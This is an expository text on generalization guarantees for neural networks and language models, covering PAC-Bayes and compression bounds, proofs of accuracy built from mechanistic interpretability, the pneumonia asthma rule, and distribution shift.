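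Randomizing the weights can shorten the description. Suppose the prior for a weight is a bell curve around 0 with standard deviation 1, and the trained value is 1. If the network works only when that weight is accurate to within about 0.01, the divergence for the weight is 6.6 bits. If the network tolerates noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the divergence falls to 1.2 bits. Networks in flat regions of the error surface, where many nearby settings work equally well, can therefore have much lower bounds.

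### MNIST and ImageNet

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used PAC-Bayes to obtain error bounds below the error of random guessing. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) calls these the first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks. John Langford and Rich Caruana had applied PAC-Bayes in 2002 to networks with only two hidden units.

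Dziugaite and Roy first trained a network in the ordinary way on a two-class version of MNIST. They then ran stochastic gradient descent again to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound itself, adjusting both the weights and the amount of noise each weight could tolerate. The resulting bounds on the true error were between 16% and 22% for networks of various shapes, while bounds from held-out data were around 3%. A VC bound, by contrast, is already vacuous for a fully connected network on MNIST with 72 units in the first hidden layer.

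The guarantee covers the retrained, randomised network but not the ordinary network that the procedure started from, although the two are close in weight space.

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, used standard methods for shrinking networks to fit on phones, which avoided retraining the network just to get a bound. These methods set most weights to zero and round the others to a few shared values. Describing the network then needs only the positions of the non-zero weights, the list of shared values, and which value each weight takes. They reduced the effective size further by adding noise to the remaining weights, as in PAC-Bayes.

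"Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale: A PAC-Bayesian Compression Approach" (Zhou et al., 2019) gave the first non-vacuous bound for a realistic network on ImageNet. An error bound is non-vacuous if it is below 100%, which is a low standard because random guessing among 1,000 classes is wrong 99.9% of the time. For a network with no training errors, the simple square-root formula gives a bound of 100% or less only if the network's description is at most about 460 kilobytes. The paper's guarantee covers the compressed network with noise added to its weights, not the original network.

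Zhou and colleagues also tested the link between memorisation and description length. With the compression method fixed, networks that overfitted more compressed less well. They proved more generally that if a learner tends to overfit, there is a limit to how far anyone can compress its models.

### Bounds for language models

Language models add two complications. First, the usual loss for predicting the next token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. This loss has no upper limit, and Hoeffding's inequality requires one. Second, the tokens in a document depend on one another, so they cannot be treated as independent examples.

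In 2023, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues addressed both problems with the first non-vacuous bounds for the pre-training of language models. They mixed a small share α of uniform guessing into the model's predictions, which keeps the loss from exceeding ln(V/α) for a vocabulary of V tokens. For V = 50,000 and α = 0.001, the limit is 17.7. The square-root term in the bound is multiplied by the range of the loss, so using 0.029 bits per example now allows a gap of about 1.8. Uniform guessing has a loss of 10.8, so such a bound can still be informative.

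The guarantee treats whole documents as the independent examples. A training method called SubLoRA keeps the models' descriptions short enough for the guarantee to apply. LoRA ("low-rank adaptation") changes each weight matrix only by adding the product of two thin matrices. SubLoRA also computes all the entries of those thin matrices from a much shorter list of trainable numbers, which it then rounds. The guarantee covers only models trained under these restrictions, and those models generated poor text.

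In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues derived bounds that use tokens instead of documents as samples. At each position, they compared the model's actual loss with its expected loss given the preceding text. These differences average out even when the tokens depend on one another, so n can be the number of tokens. The larger n let them use much milder compression and obtain non-vacuous bounds for models as large as Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, after rounding its weights. However, these bounds limit only the expected loss on the next token after passages from the training text, so they don't cover new documents, which contain other passages.

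Marc Finzi and colleagues (2025) used the same approach to study scale. A common rule for making good use of a fixed amount of computation is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. At four bits per parameter, the model's description then takes 0.2 bits per training token, whatever the model's size. Finzi and colleagues found that in larger models the loss varies less from token to token and rounding the weights degrades the model less. Their bound on the generalisation gap depends on both quantities, so it shrinks as models grow, whereas counting parameters alone would suggest that larger models overfit more. The bound applies to the rounded model and, again, to expected losses on training passages.

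### Prompts

Someone writing a prompt for a fixed language model also chooses from a huge class, but a prompt can have a very short description. A language model assigns a probability to every text, and a prompt's code length is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability. Victor Akinwande and colleagues showed in 2023 that, with thousands of examples, error bounds for image-classification prompts could be within a few percentage points of the test error.

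In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) tried this with only 150 to 300 examples. They used the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash to detect hate speech in online comments. To shorten the descriptions, they computed each prompt's probability after an introductory text describing the hate speech classification task. A search that minimised the bound selected the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which takes about 25 bits to encode.

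At 90% confidence, the shorter prompt's true error is at most 46.8%, and its test error was 11.2%. When the search maximised accuracy alone, it found a much longer prompt that takes about 120 bits to encode and has an error bound of 163%. That prompt's test error was 14.1%, but the confidence intervals for the two test errors overlap. Madras and colleagues concede that even their best bound is probably too high to be useful, though it applies to the prompt as deployed, with no compression or noise in the language model.

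### Substitute models

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, found a way to cover an ordinary, unmodified network. They train a second model, the *surrogate*, for which a good bound is available. The target network can be wrong only where the surrogate is wrong or where the two disagree, so

true error of target ≤ true error of surrogate + probability that they disagree

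Estimating the disagreement requires fresh examples but no labels. The table gives the resulting bounds at 99% confidence for two image networks:

| Bound or measurement | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured test error of the target | 0.50% | 5.84% |
| Surrogate trained on a random subset and tested on the rest | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Surrogate with a compression bound | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Surrogate with a PAC-Bayes bound | 4.83% | 28.13% |
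| Norm-based bound on the target itself | 3.1 × 10⁸% | 3.8 × 10²¹% |

The best results come from testing a surrogate on held-out data. The compression results also rely on something close to a held-out test. For CIFAR10, the surrogate was a network trained on half of the training data, plus an adjustment of about 30 bytes learned from the other half. That adjustment improved the network only slightly, if at all. A bound that penalizes only those 30 bytes is therefore nearly a test of the original network on the other half of the data.

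Two small language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, classified Amazon reviews as positive or not. The loss could not exceed 0.18. The bound was 0.059 for DistilBERT and 0.152 for GPT-2, compared with measured losses of 0.012 and 0.010.

The disagreement term is also useful on its own. Bazinet and colleagues used it to guarantee that rounding the weights of these language models to four bits would raise the error by no more than about two percentage points. The guarantee requires no bound on the error of either version, so a developer could use it to check a smaller version of a model before releasing it.

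### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a language model attempts problems, a program checks its answers, and training makes successful answers more likely. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) published the first non-vacuous bounds for this method in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They started with Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters.

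A language model samples its tokens at random, so it can give different answers to the same problem. Zhu and colleagues treat the random numbers as part of the input. Each answer is then a fixed function of the problem, the random numbers and the model, so the compression argument applies.

They first trained a "teacher" without worrying about its description length. They then trained a "student" to imitate the teacher's choice of tokens while adjusting only 16 numbers at each of 249 places in the network. Finally, they rounded those 3,984 numbers to five shared values. The bound doesn't depend on how anyone found the student, so only the student's final description counts:

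| Domain | Training problems | Description (bits) | Bits per problem | Deduction from measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 0.017 | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 0.007 | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 0.008 | 8.3 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 0.003 | 6.0 points |

The last column follows from their formula at 95% confidence. It includes 2.2 points for measuring accuracy on a sample of 4,096 training problems instead of all of them. The guaranteed accuracy exceeds the measured accuracy of the original Qwen model by 9 to 51 points, so the bounds show that the student learned something that works on new problems.

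The guarantee applies only to the rounded student, which keeps 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy, and only to new problems from the same distribution. Zhu and colleagues note that nobody has shown that much larger models can be described this briefly without losing accuracy.

The bound also requires that the starting model not depend on the sample of problems. The datasets include public benchmarks older than Qwen3.5. If pre-training included some of those problems, the description of the student leaves out part of what was learned from them, and the bound is no longer strictly valid. The same concern applies to the prompt bounds, because the hate-speech dataset is also public.

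### Why not use a held-out test?

A held-out test is simpler than any of these methods and gives a tighter bound. On MNIST, for example, it gives 3%, compared with a PAC-Bayes bound of at least 16%. Bazinet and colleagues set aside about 10,800 MNIST images to measure disagreement. If they had used the labels of those images to test the target directly, a test error of 0.5% would have given a bound of about 0.7%, instead of 1.79%. With 4,096 fresh problems, the deduction for the reinforcement-learning student would be 1.9 points. With 160 fresh comments, the bound for the hate-speech prompt would be about 20%.

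A held-out test uses up labelled examples that could have gone into training, which matters when labels are scarce, as in a study of a rare disease. In the cases above, though, holding out some data would give a much lower error bound than training on everything, unless the smaller training set made the model much less accurate.

The better reply is that a test can measure a low error but can't explain it. Zhou and colleagues write that such bounds are meant to provide evidence that some property of trained networks, in their case compressibility, is relevant to how well the networks generalise. A held-out test of the Inception network doesn't help explain why it succeeded on real labels and failed on random ones. The compression bound does, because a network that memorises random labels requires a long description.

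Even this explanation doesn't provide full algorithmic transparency, because almost all of these bounds apply to only one finished model. After retraining, someone would have to compress the new network and calculate a new bound, and testing the network again would usually be easier.

### No bound is tight everywhere

Michael Gastpar and colleagues proved in 2023 that when models have enough freedom to fit the data in many ways, no formula can take a trained network and its training data and always give a bound close to the true error. A simple version of the argument uses the same setting as the no-free-lunch example, with a million equally likely inputs and 10,000 training examples.

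In one case, coin flips determine the labels of all million inputs, and the learner happens to output exactly that labelling, so its true error is 0. In a second case, coin flips again determine the labels, but the learner copies the labels it has seen and guesses the rest at random, so its true error is about 49.5%. In both cases the model is a random labelling that agrees with the training data, so it is impossible to tell from the data and the model which case produced them. Any formula that uses only the data and the model must therefore have the same typical value in both cases. That value must be about 49.5% to be valid in the second case, which is far too high for the first.

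The learner in the first world is extremely lucky, but the problem remains even if the formula can also depend on the learner. Gastpar and colleagues showed that if a learner does well on certain families of distributions, no bound for it can be tight on every distribution. A tight bound therefore needs some assumption about where the data come from.

Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds still hold for every distribution of independent examples, but they are low only when the network that fits the data has a short description in the code chosen beforehand. Choosing the code therefore amounts to a guess about the problem. In the hate-speech example, a suitable introductory text shortened the descriptions of good prompts, but the same text could have lengthened the descriptions of good prompts for an unrelated task.

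### Is deep learning still a mystery?

Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2016 that nobody had yet found a precise formal measure under which large networks are simple. Andrew Wilson, a co-author of Lotfi's and Finzi's papers, argued in 2025 that existing theory already explains much of what people find mysterious about deep learning. In his view, a learner with a large hypothesis class need not be prone to overfitting, because it can still prefer simple models within that class. Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds describe such learners well. He also argued that harmless overfitting and double descent are not unique to neural networks.

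Good evidence supports the last claim. Both effects appear in linear regression, as an earlier section described. Zhang and colleagues themselves found that a kernel method, fitted exactly to MNIST without regularisation, had a test error of only 1.2%. The random-label experiment also refutes only bounds that ignore the labels and the trained model, and compression bounds depend on both.

But a measure of simplicity can fit the general pattern and still predict test error poorly. In the same kernel experiments, preprocessing the images halved the test error, yet the length of the weight vector, the natural candidate for such a measure, rose from 220 to 390. The numerical bounds are also still well above the measured errors in most cases, and the example of Nagarajan and Kolter shows that a bound for a simplified model may not extend to the original.

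The larger gap in the explanation is that it starts from the trained network. A short description can account for a network's low error on new data, but not for why gradient descent finds networks with short descriptions. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy similarly asked whether ordinary training necessarily produces the flat regions their bound relies on. The edge-of-stability experiments offer part of an answer, since training with large steps keeps the sharpest curvature near a fixed limit. However, that limit applies only to the sharpest directions, and a network with millions of weights can still need many bits to specify the others.

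## A small transformer: proving accuracy from the weights

A guarantee about a single trained model is much easier to prove than one about a learner, because a model with fixed weights is just a long formula. If the model accepts only finitely many inputs, trying them all gives its exact accuracy, without an i.i.d. sample or a confidence level. But even a small model may accept too many inputs to try.

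In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for shorter proofs. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a network's algorithm from its weights. Someone who knows the algorithm may be able to prove that the model is usually right without running it on every input.

### The task and the brute-force proof

Gross and colleagues trained 151 models, using different random seeds, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model is a transformer with one layer and one *attention head*, a component that gives every number in the sequence a weight and combines information from the numbers in proportion to those weights. Each model was trained on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible ones.

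The brute-force proof runs a model on all 16.8 million sequences. It takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%. For sequences of 20 numbers, the same proof would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3.

### How the attention circuit shortens the proof

The attention head gives larger numbers more weight. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, almost regardless of the last number in the sequence. In the sequence 10, 50, 47, 12, 50 therefore gets about 98% of the total weight. The head then copies the numbers into the output scores according to their weights, so 50 gets the highest score. The order of the numbers and the direct connection that bypasses the head have little effect.

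The first shortcut relies on how an attention head combines numbers. The model is right on 50, 10, 30, 20 if every wrong answer's lead over the right one is negative. If we ignore order and multiply a lead by the total weight, it becomes a sum of four terms, one for each number, and each term depends only on that number and the last number, 20. Either the term for 10 or the term for 30 is at least as large as the other, so using that number twice can't lower the sum. So if the model is right on both 50, 10, 10, 20 and 50, 30, 30, 20, it must also be right on 50, 10, 30, 20.

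It is therefore enough to check sequences made from three numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Assuming the worst order each time leaves fewer than 200,000 combinations. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the work grows with the cube of the number of possible values. It takes about 34 million operations, a four-millionth of the brute-force total, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% on average.

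The saving grows with sequence length. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 models on sequences of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. For 20 numbers, the cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average.

Testing the model on 10,000 random sequences would give a higher accuracy bound for the original task, typically about 98.6% at 95% confidence by Hoeffding's inequality. However, the cubic proof holds with certainty and shows which groups of sequences the model provably gets right. If some sequences become more common, one can reweight the groups to get a new bound without running the model again.

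### Shorter proofs give weaker bounds

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 shorter ones that avoid checking every combination of three numbers. One way to do this is to take the worst case over all third numbers that are well below the largest, and to count a sequence as wrong if its third number is too close. Another uses the fact that the attention scores follow almost a single pattern, so a short list of numbers can stand in for a 64-by-64 table. The averages for some of the strategies are as follows:

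| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Worst case over small third numbers | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Also with one pattern for attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |
| The same, with a cheaper error estimate | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

The last column estimates how many values a proof must look up because it doesn't explain them. Brute force treats the model as an arbitrary table with 64 scores for each of 16.8 million inputs. Proofs that use more knowledge of the circuit leave fewer values unexplained and are usually shorter.

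The bounds get weaker because the explanations are only approximately true. The attention scores don't follow a single pattern exactly, and a proof has to assume that the deviations reduce accuracy as much as possible. When Gross and colleagues compared models under the same strategy, the bound tended to be higher for models whose scores fitted the pattern more closely. For the strategy with the clearest trend, the fit explained 41% of the variation in the bound.

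The bound also depends on how the terms are grouped before taking minimums. Suppose one part of a score equals y and another lies between −y and −y + 0.1, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. Their sum is never negative, but adding their separate minimums gives −10. Moving the average of the second part into the first before taking minimums gives the correct minimum of 0. Without this step, the bound of 70.2% in the table falls to 34.9%.

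### Small errors accumulate

The biggest obstacle was that small errors combine. The table of attention scores is a product of several matrices. Approximating the whole table by one pattern causes little error, but it requires multiplying out the matrices, which takes time. Gross and colleagues instead tried approximating each matrix separately. They had no explanation of how the small errors interact, so they had to assume the worst combination. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound trivial.

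A simple sum has the same problem. A hundred errors of 0.01 add up to 1 if they all have the same sign, but typically to around 0.1 if their signs are random. A proof can use the smaller number only if it shows that the errors cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they do. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic arguments about typical cases, but those would no longer guarantee the result.

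### Later proofs and how far they scale

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied one-layer transformers with 512 ReLU units, which the original models lacked. The transformers were trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59. For inputs a and b, the network scores each candidate answer c using terms of the form cos(k(a + b − c)), which are largest when c is correct. Yip and colleagues found that the ReLU units calculate these terms by approximating an integral, with each unit contributing the area of one rectangle under a curve.

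This explanation let the researchers bound the approximation's error without trying every input. In their main model, the bounds were between 48% and 70% of the average size of the integral, while the actual errors were between 3% and 5%. Here too, positive and negative errors partly cancel, and the researchers had no efficient way to account for this. In 100 of the 151 models they trained, the units followed the basic pattern the explanation requires.

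In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Their verifier first builds an idealised network that follows the proposed explanation exactly. Because this network is symmetric, a single run gives the right answer's lead in score for every pair of inputs. The verifier then calculates an upper bound on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the lead is larger than this bound, the real network must be right. Verification took 0.75 seconds per model, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force.

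All of these accuracy proofs concern tiny networks, and people had to write a new argument for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to construct such a proof automatically. A *crosscoder* is a second network that describes the activity in many layers of a model using one list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The proof follows the error of this description from layer to layer:

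error after a layer ≤ K · (error before it) + new error

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. If K were 3 and each layer added an error of 0.01, the limit after ten layers would be 295. On a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the method gave informative bounds within single layers of ReLU-type units, but the bound for the whole model was vacuous.

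Other papers prove narrower claims. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits in vision models that provably agree with the full model throughout a region of inputs. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) certify how a transformer's attention behaves near one input. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) bound how closely sparse-feature networks match the language models they describe, but only one layer at a time, because their verifiers do not yet scale to a full model.

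### A bound from sparse features

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, February 2026) used features to bound the loss of whole language models. The bound is statistical, like the compression and PAC-Bayes bounds in the previous section. It relies on a *sparse autoencoder*, which rewrites the activity in one layer as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The autoencoder allowed 64 active features at a time.

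They first ran the model on 6,250 short texts and recorded which features ever became active. These features form the *pool*. They then measured the loss on 70,000 other texts, with the autoencoder's reconstruction replacing the layer's real activity and only features from the pool allowed. The bound on the original model's loss adds up four main amounts, here in bits per token:

| | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2B |
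|---|---|---|
| Measured loss with the pool | 7.35 | 6.39 |
| Difference caused by the autoencoder | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Allowance for features outside the pool | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Penalty for choosing the pool | 6.96 | 6.49 |

With a small confidence term and slight differences between runs, the main bounds were 14.84 bits for GPT-2 Small and 13.60 bits for Gemma-2B. Both are non-vacuous because they are below the loss from uniform guessing, which is 15.62 bits for GPT-2 Small and 17.97 bits for Gemma-2B.

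These bounds are still very weak. GPT-2's bound of 14.84 bits is the loss from guessing at random among 29,000 tokens, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. Its measured loss corresponds to guessing among about 165. For Gemma-2B, the bound corresponds to about 12,000 tokens out of 256,000, and the measured loss to fewer than 100.

The bound also holds only if the language model and the autoencoder are both fixed before the 70,000 texts are drawn, and if the texts are independent samples from one distribution. The texts were only 32 tokens long. Like Lotfi and colleagues, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal mixed uniform guessing into the model's predictions, but in equal parts. The pool must also cover the features active in nearly all new texts. When they used only 1,000 texts to find the pool, it missed features in about a third of cases for GPT-2, and the bound rose to 20.11 bits, which is worse than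 guessing.

As calculated, the penalty for choosing the pool depends almost entirely on the size of the dictionary, not on the model's complexity, which it is meant to measure. GPT-2's pool contained 24,399 of the dictionary's 24,576 features, and the formula greatly overestimates the number of pools of that size. Counting the ways to leave out 177 features, which is the same choice, reduces the penalty from about 7 bits to 1.4. If the pool were the whole dictionary, there would be no choice and no penalty. Gemma-2B's dictionary had only 16,384 features, so its lower penalty is no evidence that the larger model is simpler.

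Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal concede that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the model's loss would give a tighter bound. With 70,000 texts, that bound would be less than 0.1 bits above the measured loss. They defend their own bound as an explanation of why the model generalises. But the theorem does not depend on what the features mean, so a dictionary of meaningless features that reconstructed the activity equally well would give the same bound.

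### Scoring an explanation by its proof

Compact proofs test understanding better than brute force does because they use an explanation of the model to replace some of the computation. Brute force gives the best possible bound without any understanding, so the score must combine the bound with the length of the proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as a way to judge the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation.

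Work on the networks that combine rearrangements shows why such a test is useful. Two earlier groups had explained these networks differently. One supported its explanation by altering parts of a network and observing the effect. Wu and colleagues got results in the same direction from a network that they knew could not work that way. When they turned that explanation into a verifier, the verifier guaranteed an accuracy of 0% for every model. A verifier based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the 100 models.

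A high bound is strong evidence for an explanation. A low bound is only weak evidence against one, because the explanation may be incomplete or the proof may have been too pessimistic. Gross and colleagues doubled their bound with an algebraic trick that did not reduce the number of unexplained values, so the bound also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof.

### The next training run

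Each compact proof has a general part that applies to any weights in the same type of network. In Gross and colleagues' work, this part is a theorem that a certain program never outputs a number higher than the model's true accuracy, apart from rounding errors. The program needs the trained weights to compute this number, and the theorem doesn't limit how low the number can be.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks with the same procedure. The networks' average accuracy was 100%, but the verifier guaranteed nearly 100% accuracy for about half of them and 0% for the others. Many in the second group had learned a different structure. In some, the vectors that the explanation requires to be identical varied, and these networks also had a higher loss and larger weights. A proof for one network therefore doesn't show which algorithm the next training run will produce.

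We can still make a statistical claim about the learner if we treat training runs as independent samples. Of 100 runs, 45 produced a network with a guaranteed accuracy of at least 95%, so by Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that another run does the same is between 31% and 59%, at 95% confidence. This holds only for the same task and training procedure, and it doesn't explain why the runs differ. An explanation would require a theorem about training itself. Gross and colleagues cite one by Eshaan Nichani and colleagues, who proved that gradient descent on a much simplified two-layer transformer produces a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of a token and copies the token that followed it.

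Without such a theorem, a system that retrains itself could run the verifier on every new model and accept only those with a high bound. With the procedure of Wu and colleagues, the system would reject about half of the new models, even though brute force shows that the rejected models are accurate too.

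## A pneumonia risk model: what guarantees assume about the data

Most of the error bounds in the earlier sections limit how often a model will err on new examples from the same distribution as its training data. In the 1990s, researchers built models of pneumonia risk for which such a bound could have been correct, but they judged the most accurate ones too dangerous to use on patients.

### The asthma rule

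The project aimed to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) describe data on 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died. They trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models included logistic regression, nearest neighbours, a small neural network and a set of learned rules.

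Rich Caruana, who worked on that study, returned to it two decades later in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The paper reports that, on one of the project's datasets, the rule learner produced a rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the records because asthmatic patients usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher. The paper gives no figures for this explanation, but it is hard to think of a better one.

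A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that made the rule true.

### A correct bound on the wrong death rate

In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) report that, at one setting, the rule learner labelled 1,521 test patients as low risk. Of these, 15 (1%) died, a rate the clinicians considered about right. An exact binomial calculation gives an upper bound of about 1.5% on the true rate, at 95% confidence. If someone chose this setting from the 17 in the published table by looking at the test results, the union bound raises this bound to about 1.9%.

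Suppose that this model contained the asthma rule and that 200 of the 1,521 patients had asthma, of whom 2 died despite intensive care but 30 would have died at home. (These numbers for asthma are invented.) Even if home treatment made no difference to anyone else, sending all 1,521 home would lead to 43 deaths instead of 15, a rate of 2.8%. The bound of 1.5% would still be correct, because it limits the death rate of such patients *in hospital*. A million more records from the same hospitals would make the bound tighter but would not bring it closer to 2.8%.

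The researchers knew about this gap and stated in both papers their assumption that patients with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Cooper and colleagues note that the ideal data would come from randomly assigning patients to hospital or home, which would be unethical because some severely ill patients would end up at home.

A convergence guarantee wouldn't have helped either. The project's logistic regression also learned that asthma lowers risk. Its loss is convex, so retraining on the same records would reliably have produced the same mistake.

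### How reading the model exposed the fault

The researchers noticed the problem because they could read the rules. They reasoned that if the rule learner had found the pattern, the neural networks must have found it too. They could have fixed this problem in the networks, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs, but they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. Perhaps pregnant women also received especially aggressive treatment, and the networks had learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The project therefore chose logistic regression, where fixing the asthma problem meant changing one weight.

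How much this reduced accuracy depends on the dataset and the measure. One common measure is the AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Caruana and colleagues report an AUC of 0.86 for the neural networks and 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset, but a difference of only about 0.02 on the other. The 1997 comparison measured deaths among the patients each model rated as lowest-risk, and all eight models were within one percentage point of each other.

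In 2015, Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible but still readable model on the same 14,199 patients. It adds up 56 terms, each a graph of how risk depends on one feature or a pair. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests. The model showed the asthma pattern again, along with two patterns that the original project had missed, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. An expert can correct such a pattern by redrawing its graph or setting it to zero. Deleting the feature and retraining is less reliable, because correlated features such as wheezing may take over its effect.

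In Lipton's terms, the project relied on decomposability rather than algorithmic transparency. Decomposability has limits too. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what every doctor knows, and a false pattern that agreed with medical opinion would probably have stayed in the model. The 2015 model also shows risk jumping at ages 67 and 86, and its creators couldn't tell whether either jump was real.

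In a talk, Caruana (2017) imagined a health model trained on a million patients with an AUC of 0.95, and argued that it isn't safe to use until an expert can understand and edit it. That may be too strict. Cooper and colleagues suggested giving a random half of doctors access to the model and comparing patient outcomes between the two groups. Such a trial could show that a model is harmful even if nobody can read it, but some patients might suffer first, whereas reading the rules put no patients at risk.

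### A rebuilt test set

Sending the pneumonia patients home would have changed their outcomes, even though the patients were the same. Often the inputs change as well. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured how much such changes matter even when people try hard to avoid them. They built a new test set of 10,000 photographs for ImageNet by following the original procedure, taking images from the same website and a similar period and giving paid workers the same labelling task.

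Every model did worse, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Sampling error could explain only about one point of this.

One suspect was the reuse of the old test set, on which researchers had been comparing models for years. If they had gradually fitted their models to it, the newest models should have lost the most. Instead, the results closely followed a straight line:

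new accuracy = 1.11 · old accuracy − 20.2 points

A model that scored 80% on the old images therefore scored about 11 points higher on the new ones than a model that scored 70% on the old images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found out why in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Recht's team had matched the old and new images by the share of workers who agreed with the label, usually using about ten workers per image. Many of the new candidates were ambiguous images, and some of them scored well by luck. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping each of a pile of fair coins ten times and keeping those that always land heads, which look rigged but are still fair. With 40 workers per image, average agreement was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected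 for this bias, 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point accuracy drop remained unexplained.

This makes the models look better, but it does little to help someone relying on an error bound, because a subtle flaw in how careful researchers collected photographs made a bound from the old test set wrong by many times its margin. Developers still use the rebuilt set to check for overfitting, as in *DINOv3* (2025). Cruder changes to the images also still reduce accuracy. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), an effect like looking through frosted glass reduced the ImageNet accuracy of one widely used model by 9.4%.

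### Carrying a bound over to a new setting

When the data change, a bound for the old setting (the *source*) can still imply one for the new setting (the *target*). Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that for every classifier h in a class H,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½·d + λ

The *source error* is the familiar quantity that training data and held-out tests can bound.

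The *divergence* d measures how differently pairs of classifiers in H behave in the two settings. Each pair disagrees at some rate in each setting, and ½·d is the largest possible difference between a pair's two rates. If some pair disagrees on 2% of source inputs and 12% of target inputs, ½·d is at least 0.10. Measuring disagreement doesn't require correct labels, so one can estimate d from unlabelled examples, but a precise estimate needs many of them. Even with 100,000 from each setting, the theorem's allowance for sampling error is about 0.20 at 95% confidence for a class with VC dimension 10.

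The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H achieves. It is small only if one classifier works well in both settings.

The proof compares h with that best joint classifier, h\*. On the target, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target is at most ½·d higher than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error, plus ½·d, plus λ, which is the sum of h\*'s errors on the source and the target.

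Nobody can estimate λ without labels from the target. Two possible targets could have identical inputs but every label reversed, so a classifier that is always right on one would always be wrong on the other. The source data and the unlabelled target data would be the same in both cases.

The pneumonia case is an extreme example, in which the source is patients treated in hospital and the target is the same patients treated at home. The inputs are identical, so d is zero, and the source error may be low, which leaves λ as the only term that reflects the danger. If 2% of patients would survive in hospital but die at home, any classifier is wrong about each of them in one setting or the other, so λ is at least 0.02. Measuring λ would require treating such patients at home.

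If target labels are available, testing the model on them bounds the target error directly, without d or λ. Ben-David and colleagues also worked out how to weight a small labelled target sample against a large labelled source sample during training.

### When people react to the model

A model can also cause the change. Once doctors act on its predictions, patients with low predicted risk go home and no longer appear in a database of inpatients. The next model learns only from patients the previous one rated high-risk.

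People may also adjust their inputs. Colombia used a poverty score to decide which households qualified for welfare programmes. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover reported in 2011 that the distribution of scores developed a sharp break exactly at the eligibility threshold at about the time local officials received the formula. An error bound based on earlier households would not have covered the later ones.

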